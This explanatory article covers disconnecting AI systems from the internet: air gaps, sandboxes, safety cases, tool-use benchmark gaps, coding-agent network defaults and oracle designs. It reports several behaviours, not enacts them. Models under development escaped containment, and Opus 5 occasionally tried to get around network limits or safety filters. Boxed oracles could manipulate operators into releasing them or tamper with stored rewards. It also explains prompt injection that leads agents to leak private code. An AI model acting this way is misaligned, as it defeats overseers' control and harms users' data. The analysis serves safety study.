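# Disconnecting AI systems from the internet and other outputs: what it costs in usefulness and what it buys in safety

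## What it means to disconnect an AI system

Disconnecting an AI system, or isolating it, means removing some or all of the links through which it can receive information or affect anything outside its own computers. Isolation limits both the harm and the useful work the system can do, because both depend on the same links. For example, a connection that lets an AI system book a flight also lets it book the wrong one or send the customer's card number to a stranger. How much useful work a developer loses and how much safety they gain depend on which links they remove and what the system was meant to do.

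A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. The model only produces text, so it needs other software to act on that text. In tool use, the model writes a call to a search engine, a browser or a program that runs code, and the surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many such steps, reacting to each result before taking the next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to a score for the result. Developers therefore have to choose what to connect during training and testing, well before they release a product.

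An output channel is any route by which something the AI produces reaches people or other machines, such as a network cable or a line of text on a screen. Containment, or boxing, is any arrangement meant to stop an AI system from acting outside set limits, whatever the system tries. In the older literature, the term often refers to an extreme version. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry by Bloom and Multicore on the Alignment Forum, describes a powerful AI cut off from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison.

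### Degrees of disconnection

Between a live connection and complete silence lie at least six intermediate arrangements, and something still gets through in each.

| Arrangement | What can still get in | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Any page, file or message, including material that strangers have planted | Searches, messages, uploads, purchases and code, to any address |
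| List of permitted sites | Pages from the sites on the list | Requests to those sites, with whatever data the requests carry |
| Stored copy of the web | Saved pages, no fresher than the last update | Answers to the operators; nothing to live sites |
| Sandbox with no network | Files and instructions that operators place inside | Files and text that operators collect |
| Air gap | What a person carries in | What a person carries out |
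| Text on a screen only | Typed questions | Words that a person reads |
| Yes/no answers only | Typed questions | One bit per question |
| No output at all | Whatever the builders load | Nothing by design |

A stored copy of the web is a set of saved, indexed pages that a model can search and browse without accessing live sites. OpenAI turned to this arrangement for training in 2026. The model can still look up how a chemical process works, but it cannot check today's prices or fill in a form.

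A sandbox is a closed software environment, often confused with an air gap, on a computer that may itself have a network connection. It relies on software to confine the program inside, and that software can have bugs. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws for common products used for sandboxing and virtualization, which makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Every major product they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years.

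The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), which sets security standards for the US government's most sensitive computer systems, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that are not physically connected, where data crosses only manually and under human control. An air gap can surround many machines. Babcock and colleagues expected advanced AI to need a cluster of computers within one data center, connected to each other but not to the internet. Some sites use a one-way link, or data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. If it points inward, it can bring in news and software updates without letting data out. Because the transfer is automatic, such a site does not strictly meet the Committee's definition.

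The order of the arrangements is only approximate, because they restrict two different things. The more open ones restrict what the machine can reach, while a text-only screen or a yes/no rule restricts what people receive from it. A system can have one kind of restriction without the other. For example, an air-gapped network may hold agents with many tools and thousands of users, and a chatbot that only displays text may run on ordinary connected servers.

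Isolation restricts an AI system, but it can also let developers safely permit more actions. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and carries out its tool calls. Some projects run those tools directly on the host computer, some in a separate process, and some in a container, which is a more isolated software environment. All the container-based projects had a policy engine, which checks actions against rules, compared with 23% of the projects without containers. The study's security scores averaged 4.5 for containers, 3.2 for separate processes and 2.1 for no sandbox. These are correlations, and cautious developers may just be more likely to use both containers and policy engines. Still, the study plausibly explains that isolation changes which actions a developer can safely permit. For example, an agent that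 works on copies of files inside a container can be allowed to delete them, which few people would allow on their own laptop.

### Three reasons for isolating a system

Developers and users may want to disconnect an AI system to stop it from acting on the outside world, to stop outsiders from stealing it, or to keep secret data from leaking. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proposes formal checks on the software boundary around an agent, lists dangers of all three kinds: irreversible financial and system actions, and the transfer of model weights or sensitive context to unapproved destinations. An air gap helps against each danger, but the trade-off between usefulness and safety differs.

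One reason to disconnect an AI system is the worry that the system itself will act on the outside world. According to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, leading US firms disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 in which models under development escaped containment measures and reached the internet. An air gap reduces usefulness most when it is meant to prevent such actions, because an agent works through the same links it could misuse. Babcock and colleagues also point out that physical disconnection does nothing to protect the integrity of a test, the systems that monitor it, or the hardware, which a capable AI might alter in ways that last beyond the test.

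A thief may want even a model that behaves well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model with every restriction removed, which is why *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes secure weights a precondition for any safety argument that relies on restricting a model. Babcock and colleagues expected a laboratory with a working prototype of advanced AI to attract espionage. An air gap prevents remote theft of the weights, but not theft by people who can enter the building. Its drawback is largely commercial, because a company that serves the public has to run the weights on machines that the public's requests can reach.

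Secret data raises a different problem, because what needs protecting is the material users give the model, such as patient records or military plans. The model itself may be an ordinary commercial product. An organization that already keeps such material on a closed network loses relatively little by installing the model there too, because much of the work uses documents inside the network and the staff never had web access on those machines. The air gap does not prevent damage inside the network, where an agent with permission to edit files can still ruin them.

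Every air gap has ongoing drawbacks, whatever its purpose. TechTarget's *air gapping*, a trade-press explainer, notes that administrators must download and install updates by hand, and that if they neglect this, the software becomes outdated and vulnerable to newer threats. The people who carry data across the gap also make mistakes.

### Why every useful design keeps a channel open

A system with no output channel cannot send a harmful message, run code on someone else's computer or persuade anyone of anything. It is also useless for practical purposes, because it cannot deliver a diagnosis, a proof or a working program. This is the safest arrangement against the AI's own actions, but it does not prevent someone from stealing the disks. Babcock and colleagues also note that even a machine's power consumption might in principle carry a message.

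An AI system is useful only when its output changes what a person or machine does. Output that can do this can also cause harm, through error or manipulation. Bloom and Multicore point out that even an oracle, a confined AI system that may only answer questions, poses some risk because people read its text. Stronger containment would not remove that risk. *Containment Verification* excludes truthfulness, deception and resistance to persuasion from its guarantees, because a boundary that reliably blocks an unauthorized payment cannot check whether a paragraph of advice is sound.

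Designers can narrow the channel by reducing its throughput, the amount of output that crosses the boundary in a given time. A series of *n* yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so ten answers can pick one item out of 1,024. That is enough to choose the most promising of a thousand drug candidates that chemists have already listed, but too little to describe a new one. A single page of 2,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 16,000 bits, which is enough for the description and a good deal of unrequested content. Human transcription lies in between. People read an isolated AI's output and type or write it into another system instead of using a data link, so throughput depends on how fast they work.

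### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by how much restriction developers would accept. They were considering artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks.

Heavy containment is what they would want for a superintelligent system, one for which any escape that looks theoretically possible is within reach. There must be strong theoretical grounds to think that nothing can get around it. Their examples are:

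- limiting output to a small number of yes/no questions, with the answers securely shuffled before release, so that the AI has no chance to manipulate anyone;
- running the AI as a homomorphically encrypted computation, a technique in which the computer works on data that stays encrypted throughout;
- putting the data center in a very inaccessible place.

Light containment consists of measures simple enough for researchers who do not expect their project to reach human level and who will resist any inconvenience. These measures include hardware virtualization, network firewalls and software sandboxes. Babcock and colleagues doubted that they would contain a superintelligence, and thought them valuable mainly for weaker systems and for teams whose AI might otherwise escape before anyone noticed the breakthrough.

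Medium containment adds modest overhead, in computing power or in other ways. It includes preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, and adding redundant outside supervision in real time, which the developers test with varied drills. It also includes specialized hardware and instruction-level virtualization, in which software imitates a processor one instruction at a time. A measure that slows nothing down but does not work with the programming tools researchers prefer also counts as medium until someone makes it compatible.

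From this scheme, Babcock and colleagues predicted that heavy containment would probably be ruled out in a competitive race, because anyone who applied it would fall behind. Measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude, they wrote, "will have a good chance" of adoption by responsible researchers. Taken literally, that limit is generous, since an order of magnitude is a factor of ten and even a tripling of costs would stay within it. It is doubtful that a company in a close race would accept even a doubling, and the prediction rested on reasoning about incentives, without data on what developers had paid for.

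Later evidence is consistent with the general idea but doesn't test the number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises to protect its most dangerous class of model against hacking and theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, the same developer's promise for the next class down has no such qualification. The evaluation gave the developer 10% for how precisely it defined its containment measures. This is only one company, and it was writing mostly about theft, but it did state a commercial limit on security.

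Too much containment can also be dangerous. Babcock and colleagues feared a product that is "secure but unusable in practice", or one that works until a frustrated researcher disables something essential to get past a limitation. By that reasoning, a moderate measure that people keep switched on can protect better than a strict one that they bypass.

Babcock and colleagues list the air gap among their mechanisms but assign it to none of the three classes. It seems hard to classify because how much usefulness a system loses when disconnected depends on its task. A program that learns to play Atari games in a simulator loses almost nothing, while an agent that orders laboratory supplies can no longer place orders.

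### The limit on how far isolation can go

Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if its developer deploys it in a particular setting. In an argument from isolation, the developer claims that the system can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels, and that it cannot bring about an unacceptable outcome through them. Their example is an air-gapped system that interacts only with a few trusted developers.

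Clymer and colleagues rated isolation strong on practicality, which means it needs no fundamental research and a leading company could put it in place within a year. They also rated its maximum strength as strong, meaning that at its best the argument could bring catastrophic risk below an acceptable level on its own. They rated it weak on scalability.

Scalability here measures how useful an AI system can become before the argument stops applying to it. For a moderate rating, an argument must still hold for AI that can take over at least half of the cognitive work, measured by economic value, in at least one of the world's ten largest economies. Clymer and colleagues reason that isolated systems cannot reach that threshold because most cognitive tasks require interacting with the world. (One sub-heading in their appendix reads "moderate", but the reason beneath it supports only "weak".)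 They gave monitoring, in which a second model checks the first model's inputs and outputs, the same two strong ratings and a slightly better scalability rating of weak to moderate.

The rating depends on a claim that Clymer and colleagues assert without counting the tasks that need a live connection. Their example includes trusted developers, who could carry questions in and answers out. That might work for a lawyer's memo, with a day's delay, but not for a job that requires hundreds of exchanges with a website. Carrying more information in and out would let an isolated system do a larger share of the work, but it would also create more ways to cause harm that the safety case has to rule out.

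## The same model with and without its connections

Test results from 2026 allow a partial check of Clymer and colleagues' claim that most cognitive work requires interacting with the world. Developers often test a model twice on the same questions, once with tools and once without. The difference between the two scores measures how much the tools add, but it overstates what the model would lose behind an air gap, because some tools work equally well on a computer with no network.

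### What a disconnected model loses

The most obvious loss is current information, because a language model's knowledge stops at a certain date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The card, dated July 24, gives May 2026 as the end of the model's knowledge. On an isolated network, the model could not warn anyone about a software flaw that researchers discovered in June, and its knowledge would become more outdated every month.

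A disconnected model may also lose access to outside software and computation. A model sometimes makes mistakes when it does a long calculation in text, whereas a short program can add up 50,000 spreadsheet rows exactly. How much the model loses depends on where the software runs. An organization can install a spreadsheet program on an isolated computer, but it usually can't install a commercial database of court rulings that the publisher keeps on its own servers.

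Isolation also stops a model from acting, for example by filing a tax return, buying a spare part, sending an email or deploying a new version of a website. It can prepare all of these, but a person has to carry them out, so the work goes only as fast as people can check and approve it.

Finally, an agent needs feedback to correct itself. A coding agent that runs its program and reads the error message can fix the mistake, while a model that only writes text has to get the program right the first time. Some feedback, such as test results, is available inside an isolated sandbox, but an agent needs data from the live site to find out whether customers can still pay after an update.

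### Exam scores with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects that even specialists find difficult. Anthropic ran it on Claude Opus 5 without tools, and then with tools for searching the web, fetching web pages, and running code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports the same comparison for a newer model. Fable and Mythos are two versions of that model. Fable has extra safeguards and is for the general public, while Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists a newer version of both, 5.2, from November 9.

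The table gives scores from the two system cards, including some from three other tests.

| Test | What "tools" means | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Web and code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Web and code | Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Web and code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
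| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | Not specified | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| Chartography (reading charts) | Code and image cropping | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD (3D design) | Code and image cropping | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 |

Without tools, Opus 5 reached 87% of the score it got with them on Humanity's Last Exam, and Fable 5.1 reached 94%. Fable 5.1 without tools also outscored the older Opus 4.8 with tools. For exam questions like these, taking away a model's tools lowers its score about as much as switching to a somewhat older model.

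The gap was 8.4 points for Opus 5 and 4.1 for Fable 5.1, but the settings changed between the two system cards. For the September tests, Anthropic limited the fetching tool to web addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, because internal testing had shown that a less restricted tool could let a model act outside its sandbox. Anthropic also gave slightly different scores for Opus 5 in September, 56.6% without tools and 63.6% with them. The tighter tool may explain part of the drop in its gap from 8.4 points to 7.0. Within the September figures, the gap shrinks from 7.0 points for Opus 5 to 6.0 for Fable 5 and 4.1 for Fable 5.1. This might suggest that stronger models need the web less, but three models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

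The only similar figures from another developer show a much larger gap. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, an index of published scores, lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. DeepSeek reported these scores itself and did not describe the tools, so the scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. They do suggest that the gap for some models is larger than four to eight points.

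Humanity's Last Exam probably understates the value of the web, because it leaves out questions that a quick internet search would answer, and people often ask such questions at work. Anthropic also blocks websites known to discuss the exam, and marks an answer wrong if the model appears to have retrieved it from such a source. In February, Anthropic (2026) lowered the with-tools score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check found three more cases of cheating. One advantage of testing offline is that a model with no connection can't look up the answers.

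### Tools that work without a network

The largest gains in the table came from tools that need no internet connection. Chartography has 100 tasks on reading specialized charts, such as survival curves from medical trials and diagrams of wind direction. For the runs with tools, Anthropic gave the model an image-cropping tool and a container with the image and standard programming libraries. Fable 5.1's score doubled, and Opus 5's rose from 29.6% to 83.0%.

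In the BenchCAD test, the model sees pictures of a machine part from several angles and writes a program that constructs the part in three dimensions. The score is the volume shared by the model's shape and the correct shape, divided by the total volume the two shapes cover, so a perfect match scores 1. With tools, the model can run the program, look at the shape and correct errors, whereas without them it never sees the result. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement with tools to this visual checking.

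An air-gapped site could install the same container and cropping tool and keep most or all of these gains. Scores "without tools" therefore overstate what an air gap takes away, because those tests remove software and feedback as well as the web, and an isolated computer can still provide much of the software and feedback.

ProgramBench tests how well an agent can code with only local software. The agent receives a finished program and its documentation. Without using the internet, it must write source code that behaves the same way. The tasks range from small utilities to large systems such as the FFmpeg video software. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one working session and 93% after five, each continuing from the previous session's code. The original programs are open source, so an agent with an internet connection might have found the code online.

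In mathematics, even local tools added little. The ArXivMath questions come from the abstracts of recent research papers. Anthropic ran 49 problems four times each, so Mythos 5.1's scores correspond to 179 correct attempts out of 196 without tools and 184 with them. Tools added one correct attempt for Opus 5. Anthropic cautions that Mythos 5.1's training data may have included some of the abstracts. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, avoids this problem for Opus 5 because it was held in July, two months after the model's knowledge ends. Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on the six problems without tools, and a gold medal required 29. An isolated model can do this kind of work because the question contains all the information it needs.

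### Tasks that depend on a connection

Other tasks are almost impossible offline. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the open web, and Opus 5 scored 90.8% on it with web search, page fetching and code. Ten copies working together reached 93.6%. Without a connection, the model could answer a question only if it had memorized the fact in training. A stored copy of the web might preserve part of its ability to look things up.

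OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an agent can operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the mouse and typing. It has 108 long tasks, each allowing up to 500 actions. Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available partial credit and met every requirement in 41.7% of its attempts. It would score zero if it could only print text for someone to read.

The computer in OSWorld 2.0 is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, so a developer can train and test an agent's ability to act without letting it affect anything that matters. But the agent's work is useful to a business only when its actions reach real accounts and customers, for example by paying a supplier's invoice.

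BrowseComp and OSWorld 2.0 support Clymer and colleagues' view that isolation rules out a lot of useful work, while the mathematics results show that isolated models can still do some difficult work almost as well. None of these tests measures what share of paid work needs connections. Test designers choose tasks they can grade, so they rarely include jobs such as contract negotiation, in which the other party has to reply.

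### Factual errors with browsing on and off

A model with web access can look up a fact before stating it. In 2025, OpenAI measured how this affects the accuracy of gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, using three public tests that break long answers into separate claims and count the false ones.

| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
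| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The figures come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Browsing helped most on FActScore, a test of biography writing, where it reduced false claims from about 37 in 1,000 to 10. Many biographical details appear in only a few places, so a model is less likely to remember them correctly from training. Browsing also helped OpenAI's older o3 model, which scored better on questions about people and general facts in the ChatGPT agent system card, where it could browse, than in its own system card, where it could not.

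The error rate also depends heavily on what people ask. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in real ChatGPT conversations were wrong even with browsing on, a higher error rate than on any of the three public tests with browsing off. A hospital or law firm that wants to know how many more errors an isolated model would make has to measure them on its own questions.

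### How chatbots came to use the web

Large language models started out mostly offline. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a research version of its GPT-3 model that answered questions using a text-based web browser. But ChatGPT had no web access when the company released it to the public in November 2022, and its knowledge ended in 2021. Microsoft released a chatbot connected to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In March, about fifteen months after presenting WebGPT, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services, including travel booking and grocery shopping.

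People concerned about AI risk had debated boxing for years before this. In online discussions around that time, some complained that nobody had campaigned for companies to keep their models off the internet. They thought the community had accepted that no box could hold a superintelligence and then lost interest in boxing weaker systems too. One wondered whether a strong campaign might have delayed the Bing chatbot and ChatGPT plugins by a year or two. Others disputed this history, saying that many people had doubted boxing would work for long, but that the community had never reached a consensus against using it to gain a few months or years.

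It is hard to say whether a campaign would have worked. Users wanted current answers, and offline chatbots would have had to compete with ones that could search. But developers have since kept some products offline by default without a campaign, in a field where customers had an obvious reason to want them offline.

### Why coding agents often start with the network off

Coding agents write and run software for a user, often with access to private code and passwords. In practice they also need the internet, because most programs depend on free libraries that developers download from public sites.

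OpenAI's cloud-based coding agent, Codex, began in 2025 with no internet access while it worked on a task. OpenAI added access as an option in early June of that year, according to *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the current rules. Setup scripts have full internet access so that they can download the libraries a project needs. When the agent takes over, the connection is off unless the user has turned it on. Users who turn it on can allow all sites or only chosen ones, and OpenAI provides a list of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need. Users can also restrict the agent to the types of web request that normally retrieve information, blocking those that normally send or change it.

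This arrangement preserves much of the agent's usefulness because programmers can often predict which libraries a task will require. The agent has difficulty when it turns out to need another library halfway through the task.

OpenAI similarly turns the network off by default for commands that Codex runs on a user's own computer. Web search is a separate feature. According to Vaughan's (2026) guide for programmers, the command-line version of Codex searches cached pages by default, and users can switch to live search or turn search off. GitHub is less strict with its Copilot coding agent, which has internet access through a firewall that limits the sites it can reach.

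### Prompt injection

The main security reason for these limits is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in material it will read, such as a web page. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as text in the same conversation, and it can't always distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug that a stranger has reported. If the report contains a hidden instruction to send private code to an outside address, the agent may follow it.

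A network connection can bring an attacker's hostile text in and carry stolen data out. If the network is off during a task, the agent may still read hostile text that arrived with a library during setup, but it has no direct way to send the data to anyone. GitHub gives the same reason for its firewall, and adds that Copilot might also leak information through surprising behavior without any attacker involved.

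A list of permitted sites gives weaker protection. OpenAI's ready-made list includes github.com, where anyone can post a bug report, so an agent restricted to that list can still come across hostile instructions. The list mainly limits where the agent can send data. Even so, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the overall design was sensible because access is off by default and users who turn it on can choose the sites.

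Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reported gains for Opus 5 in coding, computer use and browsing, and said that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an outside test. If this continues, developers will have less reason to keep the network off. For now, OpenAI advises users to allow only the access a task requires and to review the agent's work. The review matters offline too, because a hidden instruction could lead the agent to write a security flaw into the program, which would start causing damage once someone used it.

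### How a sandbox can let an agent do more

In the examples so far, isolation either reduced what a model could do or left it about the same, but it let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ask for permission less often. In October 2025, Anthropic added sandboxing that restricts which files the agent's commands can reach and which network connections they can make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

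Anthropic had been using human approval to do the job that the sandbox now does. Without a sandbox, almost any command might delete an important file or send data to a stranger, so Claude Code asks the user before running it. With a sandbox, the user sets the limits once, in advance. A command that stays within those limits can do little damage elsewhere, so the agent can run it without asking and keep working while the user is away.

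Fewer prompts may also make the remaining ones more effective. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. Sixteen unusual requests will probably get more careful attention than a hundred mostly routine ones.

The 84% figure is limited evidence because it comes from Anthropic's own staff and counts only interruptions, not how much more work the agent completed or how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. Anthropic has still kept to the approach. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports the company's argument that fixed limits on files, network access and running programs are necessary, and that permission prompts and the model's own training are not enough on their own. The company had also revised some designs after failures, some of which involved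 network routes it had deliberately left open.

A sandbox of this kind is also far from an air gap. The built-in version restricts only the commands that Claude Code runs through the command line, while Claude Code's file-editing tools and some extensions run outside the sandbox. Anthropic says that if any outgoing traffic is possible, the agent can still leak whatever data it can read. Restrictions can also interfere with the agent's task, and Anthropic found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around network limits or safety filters to finish what a user had asked for, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Even when the sandbox works perfectly, the user's requests and the files that Claude reads still travel to Anthropic's servers, because the model runs there. To remove that connection, an organization would have to run a model on its own computers.

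## A sealed machine that only answers questions

An oracle only answers questions, and people decide what to do with its answers. It has no tools, whereas a model that an organization runs on its own computers may still have tools that can change files there. Most oracle designs have never been built, and researchers intended them for a machine far more intelligent than any person. Every design gives up some usefulness, and the designs differ mainly in which questions the oracle can still answer.

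### Why isolation alone did not seem enough

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They saw no strong reason to think AI would stop at human level, and worried that a much more capable system with flawed goals would have great power over the future. An oracle might let people use a system that capable before anyone knows how to give it reliably good goals.

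*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists the main restrictions researchers have suggested for oracles. Each restriction makes an oracle less useful in a fairly direct way.

| Restriction | What users lose |
|---|---|
| Physical security around the computers | Remote access, since staff have to work on site |
| No robots or other equipment under the machine's control | Speed, since people carry out every experiment or repair |
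| Yes/no answers, or a similar limit | Any answer that the questioner has not already thought of |
| A simulated world for the machine to run in | Some relevance, since the simulation may differ from reality |
| A reset after every question | Continuity, since users have to explain the background again each time |

An AI kept behind locked doors and without robot arms could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world". It could promise an end to poverty or disease, guess each person's weaknesses, and exploit rivalries within an organization until somebody decided that releasing it was the right thing to do. Unselfish operators would be no safer, because the offer could appeal to their concern for others.

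In a follow-up, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong added that people might become dependent on the machine. He still judged oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". That is hard to dispute if we compare the same machine with and without its connections, since the connected version can do everything the oracle can and more. It is less clear for society as a whole, because if people trust oracles more, they may build more powerful ones or check the answers less carefully.

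### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to remove the machine's incentive to manipulate anyone. They started from a worst case in which a perfectly isolated machine can affect the world only through its answers, but is arbitrarily intelligent. At least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and being released would give it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle always gives the answer that gets it released.

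Switching the machine off before anyone reads its answer would solve this, because a release after the shutdown earns no reward. It would also make the machine useless, since a correct answer would earn no more than nonsense. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gets around the problem with a lottery:

1. Operators ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
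2. The oracle gives its answer. With some small probability, the system then hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

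The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score for accuracy. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the oracle gets no reward for any answer that people read, including one designed to win its release.

The score has to make an honest forecast the best strategy. One suitable score is the negative squared error, −(F − o)², where F is the outcome and o is the oracle's answer. Suppose a share price is equally likely to end at 80 or 120. An answer of 100 is always off by 20 and scores −400, while an answer of 120 scores either 0 or −1,600, for an average of −800. In general, the expected score is −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)², where E[F] is the average outcome and Var(F) measures the spread around it. The oracle can't affect that spread when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by giving the average.

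Users lose the answers that the lottery erases, and they can't safely replace them by asking another oracle the same question. The original oracle might anticipate this, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people had read the replacement. Rare erasures also slow down training, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If the lottery erases 1% of answers, it takes about 50,000 questions to collect 500 scored ones.

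Operators also have to measure the outcome after every erasure. For example, a doctor who asks whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if the hospital tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Somebody has to pay for that trial without having seen the forecast. The automated scoring must also be impossible to manipulate, or the oracle could earn its reward by corrupting the score.

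In return, the answers can be long. Operators can ask for hundreds of forecasts at once and add up the scores, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how much information the answers contain.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which may differ from what happens when people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When the forecast was erased unread, each company earned a fixed baseline profit between 0 and 25. When the public saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the forecast, so a company with a baseline of 6 and a forecast of 6 earned 7.8.

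As training went on, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because even when the network has learned the baseline perfectly, every company whose forecast is published earns 30% more than predicted.

An oracle rewarded for published forecasts could be more accurate. For the same company, it could predict 10.5, and the prediction would come true, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. But the forecast itself would have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual design gives up this kind of accuracy to remove the oracle's incentive to steer events.

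The machine's predictions of what would happen if nobody read them are probably more useful as warnings than as forecasts. An official deciding whether to evacuate a town needs to know how many people a flood would kill without the forecast, but an investor needs to know what the price will be after other investors have read the same forecast.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle lets people read every answer but limits what the answer can be. Operators write a list of permitted answers and try to make sure none of them could lead to the machine's release. An answer chosen from a list of *N* carries log₂(*N*) bits, so one from a list of 32 carries five bits and one from a list of 500 carries about nine. At ten yes/no answers per session, an oracle would need 1,600 sessions to send one page of 2,000 characters.

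Suppose an oracle must pick, from a list of companies, the one whose share will perform best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the length of the list and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. On a list of five, choosing the best performer earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might spread a dangerous message over many answers that look harmless individually.

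Because people read the answer before the outcome, the oracle may bring about what it predicts. If it predicts that a company's shares will rise, investors may buy them and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the best after people hear it. Asking which of 32 sites has the most oil works well, because the answer can't change where the oil is. Asking which of 32 politicians will become prime minister is a bad idea if the oracle's choice could turn an outsider into the favorite.

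With enough ingenuity, an oracle limited to a short list of answers can still help with subtle questions. For example, a foundation might ask which of its proposed research projects is most likely to succeed. If it funded only the oracle's choice, it would have nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. The foundation then has to pay for a second project that wasn't picked on merit.

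Splitting a long answer between oracles can be unsafe. Suppose operators trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could send half of a dangerous message, and both would gain if it worked. Low-bandwidth oracles are therefore most useful for problems that people can divide into small steps and check one at a time.

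Restricting output to a short list of possible answers makes it harder for the machine to introduce a plan of its own, but people can still make bad decisions by trusting its answers. A wrong one-bit answer about whether to approve a drug, for example, could harm as many patients as a misleading hundred-page report.

### Sealing the operator in with the machine

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The computer has no outside connection and sits in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints ordinary text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns zero.

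The machine is "myopic" because its algorithm maximizes only the reward for the current episode. It could affect the outside world only by persuading the operator to act after leaving the room. By then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed, so even a successful plan to take over the world wouldn't increase them. Cohen and colleagues include an operator because some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, need a person to judge the result. They don't count the operator as a safety measure.

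A human mentor, separate from the operator, helps the machine learn by choosing its actions in some episodes. The mentor is more likely to take over when the machine expects to learn a lot from the episode, but the probability of this falls toward zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the machine eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because people rarely learn everything they could from what they observe.

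The argument about the door is incomplete. The computer stores rewards in memory, so the machine might come to treat whatever that memory contains as its true reward. It could then increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later tampers with the memory.

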